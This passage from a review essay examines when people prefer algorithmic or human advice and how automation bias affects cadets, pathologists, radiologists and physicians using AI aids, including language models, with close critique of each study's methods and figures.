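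A negative result means a preference for the algorithm. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and falls towards 0 as the evidence becomes more precise. When the evidence is vague, w is close to 1 and people have to rely on what they believe about the source.

Suppose someone expects an average quality of 70 from a human and 85 from an algorithm, and likes both equally. If w is .8, the algorithm's advantage is 12 points. If the evaluator can examine the answer closely and w falls to .1, the advantage is only 1.5 points. A preference that comes from liking or disliking machines would not shrink this way, because the second part of the formula doesn't depend on the evidence.

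### Economists and chatbots

Antoniou tested the model with 349 people in Britain in March 2025. Each participant judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and earned 50 pence for each correct judgment. Some participants saw only objective questions, which had clear mathematical answers, while others saw only subjective ones, which involved policy or judgment under uncertainty. Labels attributed the answers to economists or AI chatbots, or gave no source, but the answers were the same under every label.

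The label made no significant difference for either kind of question, and its effect did not differ significantly between them (p = .440). Participants accepted more of the answers to the subjective questions, regardless of who had supposedly given them.

This recent comparison is useful because it uses chatbots and varies the type of question while keeping the answers constant. But even the subjective questions had an official right answer, which the researchers defined as one that at least 70 per cent of academic economists agreed on, so the experiment didn't include matters of pure taste.

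It also measured whether people accepted an answer, not how far they moved from their own. On the objective questions, Antoniou tested for equivalence by treating any difference smaller than 1.5 on a scale from −5 to 5 as negligible, so the test could miss a modest preference.

Antoniou suggests that participants may have considered economists and chatbots equally capable. If so, the model predicts no preference on either kind of question, which is what the experiment found. Like Prahl's experiment, this one changed the type of task without making the machine seem clearly more capable than the human source. Testing this explanation would require asking participants how accurate they expected each source to be on these questions, not just how much they trust algorithms in general.

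### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis can look for patterns across far more tasks than any single experiment. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They argue that people favour AI over a human only if the AI seems more capable and the task doesn't seem to need a personal approach.

According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each study's setting on both questions. On average, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations where both conditions held, and favoured humans by 0.50 where they did not.

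The need for personal treatment explains some cases that capability alone would not. MIT's *How we really judge AI* says people tend to resist AI in medical diagnosis, for example, because they think a human will better recognise their individual circumstances. Yet diagnosis has a right answer, since a patient either has the disease or does not. MIT Sloan gives predicting sales as an example where people favour AI, although there is no right answer yet. Both examples go against the claim that people favour machines when there is a right answer and humans when there is none.

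The ratings reflect how a few coders judged each setting, and the original participants may have judged it differently. Settings where machines seem capable may also differ in other ways, such as involving more numbers or less personal risk. The two ratings therefore predict preferences across studies, but the analysis can't prove that either one causes them.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists other features the analysis tested, including whether the AI was a physical robot or an algorithm, whether participants compared both sources, and whether researchers measured attitudes or behaviour. The preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, as it was in the soldier and luggage experiments.

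Other meta-analyses also find that context matters. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants in two decades of consumer research. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI, but their responses varied with the setting and with what researchers called the AI. Zehnle and colleagues argue that consumers' resistance is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) analysed 287 effects from more than 119,000 people and found that an AI's capability was one of the features that influenced whether people accepted it.

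These averages include studies of products, services and delegated decisions as well as advice, so we can't use them to estimate how much weight people give to a number from a computer. But they make it hard to call a preference for machines robust without specifying the machine, the human and the task.

### Four variables that studies confuse

The claim about demonstrability conflates four things: whether a right answer exists, whether the task seems objective, whether the machine seems more capable than the human, and whether people can check the advice. These often occur together. An arithmetic problem has a right answer, seems objective, suits a computer and is easy to check. An experiment that compares arithmetic with art therefore can't show which of the four matters.

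The table compares the main experiments on three of them. It leaves out perceived objectivity because most of these experiments didn't ask participants about it.

| Task | Did a right answer exist at the time? | Could people check the advice? | Who seemed more capable? | Whom did people favour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital forecasts | Not yet | No | The person | The person, slightly |
| Relief forecasts | Not yet | No | The person | Neither |
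| Man's weight from a photograph | Yes | No | Not measured | The algorithm |
| Song chart | Not yet | No | Not measured | The algorithm |
| Romantic attraction | No answer key | No | Not measured | The algorithm |
| Ranking states by air passengers | Yes | No | The algorithm | The algorithm |
| Sweets in a box | Yes | No | The AI | The AI |
| Word association | Yes | Yes | Not measured | The algorithm |
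| Economics questions | Yes, some by consensus | Partly | Not measured | Neither |

Whether a task has a right answer is a poor predictor of whether people prefer the algorithm's advice. People favoured the algorithm on tasks that had a right answer, on tasks that did not have one yet, and on tasks where the experimenters had no way of scoring answers. They showed no preference on economics questions that had right answers.

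Perceived objectivity explains the preference better than demonstrability does, since Castelo and colleagues changed people's use of algorithms by changing how objective the same task seemed. But it doesn't easily explain why people favoured an algorithm for judging romantic attraction, or why they treated chatbots and economists alike on mathematical questions.

Perceived capability is the best predictor of the four. In the four rows where researchers measured it, people favoured the machine in both tasks where it seemed more capable, and in neither of the two where the person seemed more capable. Four rows are little evidence on their own, but the pattern agrees with Qin's analysis of 163 studies and with Castelo's finding that people use algorithms more when the algorithms seem to have the abilities a task requires. Information about an algorithm can also change people's choices. *In Praise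 of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings, and that a significant number moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, though many others did not.

People's beliefs about capability still don't fully predict whose advice they use. Dzindolet's students expected a computer to make far fewer errors than another student, but they underused the computer's advice more. Research on medical diagnosis suggests that people may also prefer a less capable human because they want personal treatment.

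The variable closest to what Laughlin and Ellis meant by demonstrability is whether people can check the advice, but researchers have tested it least. An experiment could test it with number sequences. Everyone would receive the same suggested next number from a computer or a person, but half would also see the rule that produced it, so they could check that the number fitted the sequence. Before starting, participants would say how accurate they expected each source to be. If people favour the computer because they think it is more capable and they can't check the answer themselves, seeing the rule should reduce the preference, most of all among those who had expected the computer to be much more accurate.

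## Expertise, confidence and real stakes

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers who lost little by being wrong. Among the few professionals, Logg's security experts largely ignored the algorithm's forecasts, while experienced pilots in a simulated cockpit still followed mistaken automation. More recent experiments have tested military cadets, pathologists and radiologists on tasks they had trained for. Few of these experiments included a human advisor, so most can show automation bias only in the sense of over-reliance.

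### How skill and confidence should change reliance

The better people are at a task, the less weight they should give any particular advisor. Suppose an advisor's typical error is 8 points. By the formula for the best weight on advice, a novice with a typical error of 15 should give the advice a weight of 0.78, and an expert with a typical error of 5 should give it 0.28. So experts who follow bad advice less often than novices may just know more. To find out which group is more biased, we would have to compare each group's reliance on advice with the reliance its skill justifies.

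People should rely on an aid more in cases where they are less confident. For example, a doctor might be sure of half her diagnoses, and right about 95 per cent of those but only 60 per cent of the rest. An aid might be right 85 per cent of the time on both kinds of case. If she kept her own answer when she was sure and took the aid's when she wasn't, she would be right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent alone and 85 per cent if she always copied the aid.

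If her confidence were unrelated to her accuracy, the same habit would make her right only about 81 per cent of the time, and she would do better to copy the aid. Self-confidence helps people reject bad advice, but it also makes them reject good advice unless they tend to be confident when they are right.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their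 answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

The main error analysis covers only the algorithm's advice on the five easier aircraft, which participants could check against a guide. It counts trials rather than people.

| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to the algorithm's wrong answer | 143 (9.0 per cent) | 20 (3.9 per cent) |
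| Counted as rejecting the algorithm's correct answer | 718 (45.1 per cent) | 229 (44.4 per cent) |

The public followed wrong advice more than twice as often as the cadets, a statistically significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected correct advice.

The percentages are hard to interpret because it isn't clear which trials they include. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But the totals are about what we would expect if they had kept every easy trial with advice from the algorithm. In that case, about half the trials had correct advice, so nobody could have followed wrong advice on them. A separate analysis gives better estimates of how susceptible each group was, because it covered only trials with wrong advice. After adjusting for practice scores, age,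 sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, it estimated that the public followed wrong advice 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent.

A more serious problem is that the figures for rejecting correct advice may include trials where the participant and the algorithm agreed from the start, which would count keeping a correct answer as rejecting advice. Cadets were right on 77 per cent of practice trials. If their first answers were as good in the main task, and half of the 516 trials had correct advice, that advice contradicted them only about 59 times. They changed their answer on 29 of the trials with correct advice, so they would have rejected it about 30 times, not 229. The similar percentages therefore don't establish that cadets were as reluctant as the public to take good advice.

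Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may have helped the cadets resist wrong advice, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The public got only 52 per cent of practice trials right, about the same as guessing, despite unlimited time and feedback after every answer. Some may not have understood the task or tried very hard. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but effort is harder to adjust for. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

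The cadets also had little to lose. They received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course total for completing the survey, whatever their score. They may one day make such decisions in combat, but the experiment did not reproduce those stakes.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathologists and other pathology staff on work that resembled their own. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too little tumour DNA.

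Participants first judged the images alone. Two weeks later, they judged them again with predictions from a working AI system. About half of its predictions were highly accurate, and the others contained substantial errors. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

With the AI's help, participants' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To measure automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, 25 per cent being the minimum share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7 per cent, a participant who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer that agreed with it. In 29 others, a participant who had been wrong changed to a right answer.

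The 7 per cent is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the participant was wrong to begin with or the AI was right. When wrong advice followed a correct first judgement, participants must have overturned that judgement more often than this. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI, because people who judge the same image twice often give slightly different answers. Someone who first estimated 27 per cent could easily say 23 two weeks later. The experiment didn't include a group that repeated the task without the AI, so it can't show how often this happens.

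Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. They modelled each assisted estimate as a combination of the participant's earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's prediction (weight 0.44). They interpret the second weight as a moderate anchoring effect.

This may not be a bias. A weight near one half is about right when a person and an advisor are equally accurate. The model would probably have assigned some weight to the AI's prediction even if nobody had looked at it, because accurate predictions and fresh human estimates both follow the true percentage.

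Reliance on the AI was higher under time pressure, averaging 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = .017). Harmful reversals were no more common under time pressure, with 19 in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4), but errors varied so much from case to case that the difference could easily be chance.

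More experienced participants relied on the AI less, as they should if they were also more accurate. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step experience scale, and by 0.03 with each extra point of confidence they reported when working alone (p = .050). Reliance rose by 0.08 with each extra point of confidence in their assisted answers. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling confident with the AI may increase dependence on it, but participants gave these ratings along with their answers, so they may have felt surer because the AI agreed with them.

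### When radiologists receive wrong suggestions

Some reader studies in radiology have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

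| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

These gaps combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. They also show that an aid can hide differences in skill. When the suggestions were right, inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as very experienced ones, and hospital managers who saw only those results might conclude that the inexperienced radiologists needed no supervision.

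In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a sharper division by training. Twenty radiology residents read 15 fictional breast-imaging reports written by a language model. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and each resident saw either an estimate that matched expert opinion or a deliberately wrong one. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77 per cent of cases with a matching estimate and 45 per cent with a wrong one. Residents in their last two years, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, were right in 91 per cent and 89 per cent of cases, respectively.

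The report the residents had just read contained the evidence against a wrong estimate, so they did not have to search an image for it. The junior residents may not have understood the findings, in which case the right answer was demonstrable to their seniors but not to them.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also reports that experience protected people against the AI's false alarms. Nine readers examined scans for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but 7 of 30 when it raised false alarms. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

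However, long experience did not protect the mammogram readers in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) from automation bias. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent when they read alone to 39 per cent when they used the AI.

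The AI's false alarms had no such effect. The readers correctly cleared 21 per cent of those cases alone and 39 per cent with the AI, even though its advice was wrong. The low figure without the AI suggests that these images looked suspicious to people too.

The difference between misses and false alarms may explain why experience seemed to help in the aneurysm study but not here. An expert can look at a spot the AI has marked and see that it is harmless, but can catch a miss only by searching the whole image. Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found that, for cancers the AI missed, readers fixated less often with the AI than without it (0.44 versus 0.47 times a second). This fits the idea that people look less carefully when an aid reports nothing, although the difference is small.

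All these studies are small. The aneurysm figures for each level of experience come from 30 readings, and Taib and colleagues had no group that read the cases twice without AI. Still, experts are not immune. In Dratsch's study, even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

### Experts doing their own work

A 2025 review of research on explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their recommendations, suggests that automation bias is weaker when experts do tasks that match their jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that nine of the studies they collected found the bias and four did not. They break these down as follows:

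| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers with no stake in the task | 5 | 0 |
| Domain experts on a task unlike their work | 2 | 0 |
| Domain experts on a task like their work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

The middle column adds up to ten rather than nine, and the list of nine includes one study twice, so the exact count is uncertain.

If we accept the breakdown, three of the seven studies of experts on familiar tasks found the bias, compared with all seven of the others. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives a p-value of about .07, so the difference could be due to chance. Counting studies also gives a tiny experiment as much weight as a large one, and a small experiment can easily miss a bias that exists.

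Ziadeh and Knoche also note that most of the studies that found the bias asked people to predict the future, which may increase reliance because prediction is harder than judging the present. They suggest that online workers want to finish quickly and so have little reason to examine the advice. That is plausible, and a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to doctors. But seven studies can't establish that professionals have little automation bias in their own work, especially since Taib's experienced readers missed so many cancers on a task close to their own work.

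### When the aid is a language model

A language model can explain a diagnosis in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that such writing conveys more confidence than the answer deserves. It calls this plausible, but notes that the studies it identified did not test it directly.

The reasons given for an answer can also help doctors judge it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The only errors in the output were the model's own.

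Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning from the model were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Those who received a single diagnosis or a list of five did not improve significantly. When the model's main diagnosis was wrong, radiologists repeated it about 30 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25 to 31 per cent with a single diagnosis. With the list, they repeated the model's wrong first diagnosis 63 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on whether the model's explanation was accurate, though we might have expected a list to make them consider the alternatives.

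But the model made different mistakes in each format. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it gave a list, five when it gave a single diagnosis and four when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Some of its benefit may therefore have come from better answers rather than from explanations that were easier to check. A radiologist could also have reached the same wrong diagnosis as the model independently, particularly in a hard case.

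Doctors can also rely too little on a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent among those with access to a language model and 74 per cent among those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access gained little of that advantage, much like the people in detection tasks who would have done better by copying their aid. Models have improved a great deal since then, so doctors who treat a current one with the same caution could miss out on a larger improvement.

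In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, diagnoses from language models improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased responses from the models greatly reduced the gains, and further reasoning by the models did not restore them.

Over-reliance becomes harder to study as models make fewer errors. If a model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, someone who works through 20 cases has only a one-in-three chance of seeing an error. Researchers therefore add errors. The advice was wrong in 30 per cent of Dratsch's later cases, nearly half of Taib's and about half of Atman's. These rates may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation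 whose accuracy varied.

Experiments may therefore understate how readily people accept each error but greatly overstate how many errors they will meet. For example, if an aid is wrong in 30 of 100 cases and users accept half of its errors, they will make 15 mistakes. If a better aid is wrong in two of 100 cases and users accept 90 per cent of its errors, they will make about two.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of this evidence comes from written cases rather than live consultations. In a live consultation, the model's suggestion can influence what the doctor asks next, so wrong advice could affect which evidence the doctor collects as well as how they interpret it.

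Many uses of language models have no right answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people wrote with help from a chatbot, and both the opinions in their text and their own opinions moved towards those the chatbot suggested. The influence resembles that of advice on a factual question, but researchers can't classify it as misuse just by counting errors, because there is no correct opinion to compare the result with.

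The report concludes that people show automation bias with AI "in some contexts", and that evidence of it in generative AI tasks has accumulated since January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. In one randomised experiment the report cites, 2,784 participants annotated material with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. These results support both the effort account and the account based on beliefs about machines.

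The report also cites a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower three months after they began using it. If that loss is typical, experience may offer less protection over time, because people who rely on AI may lose some of the skill they need to catch its mistakes. But the report describes major gaps in the evidence, with few long-term studies and little data available to researchers on how people use these systems in practice.

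### Would a colleague have had the same influence?

None of the pathology, radiology and language-model experiments above compared the AI's advice with a person's. The West Point experiment did, and the source of the advice made little difference. The public changed their answers 12.1 per cent of the time after advice from the algorithm and 11.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst. For cadets, the figures were 6.5 and 6.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, Kahn and colleagues report significant differences between conditions in the full public sample of 9,000 adults, so the smaller sample may have been too small to detect a slight preference.

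These results fit poorly with the idea that high expectations of machines make people follow them more. Many more members of the public agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. Yet neither group clearly favoured the algorithm's advice. Cadets paid more attention to whether the source had "undergone extensive testing and training", changing their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it had and 4.6 per cent when it was still in training.

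A recent experiment with members of the public had a similar result. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or made by AI, with guidance that supposedly came from AI or from humans. The guidance was right half the time, so someone who ignored it would have agreed with it on about 40 faces. Participants agreed with the AI on 48.4 faces and with the humans on 46.9, so both groups relied slightly on the guidance. The difference between the groups was not significant.

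Among participants given AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in other humans made no difference among participants given human guidance. Participants received a flat fee, so this experiment provides little evidence about professional work.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, compared the two sources in a study of radiologists. In breast screening, two people commonly read each mammogram. In this study, four radiologists were the second readers of mammograms from 220 women, after either a commercial AI system or one of five other radiologists had read them first. The second readers could see the first reader's marks, but the researchers told them who or what had made the marks in only half the cases.

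The final decision was right for 80.8 per cent of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0 per cent when a radiologist did. The AI's figure was lower mainly because it raised more false alarms. After the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. Second readers were better at correcting the AI's mistakes than their colleagues', especially its false alarms, but they also dismissed 13 marks where the AI had correctly found cancer.

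The AI and the human readers made different mistakes, so this result may not reflect a preference for human advice. Second readers corrected 63 per cent of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits and 21 per cent of those about harmless masses. If the AI made more mistakes that were easy to recognise, radiologists would have corrected it more often even without knowing it was an AI. To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers would have had to show all readers the same marks, telling some that the marks came from the AI and others that they came from a colleague.

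Evidence from breast cancer screening shows that radiologists making decisions about actual patients also influence each other. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that in the UK, second readers agree with the first reader more often when the first reader is the more experienced of the two, but it found no harm to the service as a result. It also describes a separate study in which second readers who could see the first reader's opinion were more likely to recall a woman for further tests if the first reader had done so.
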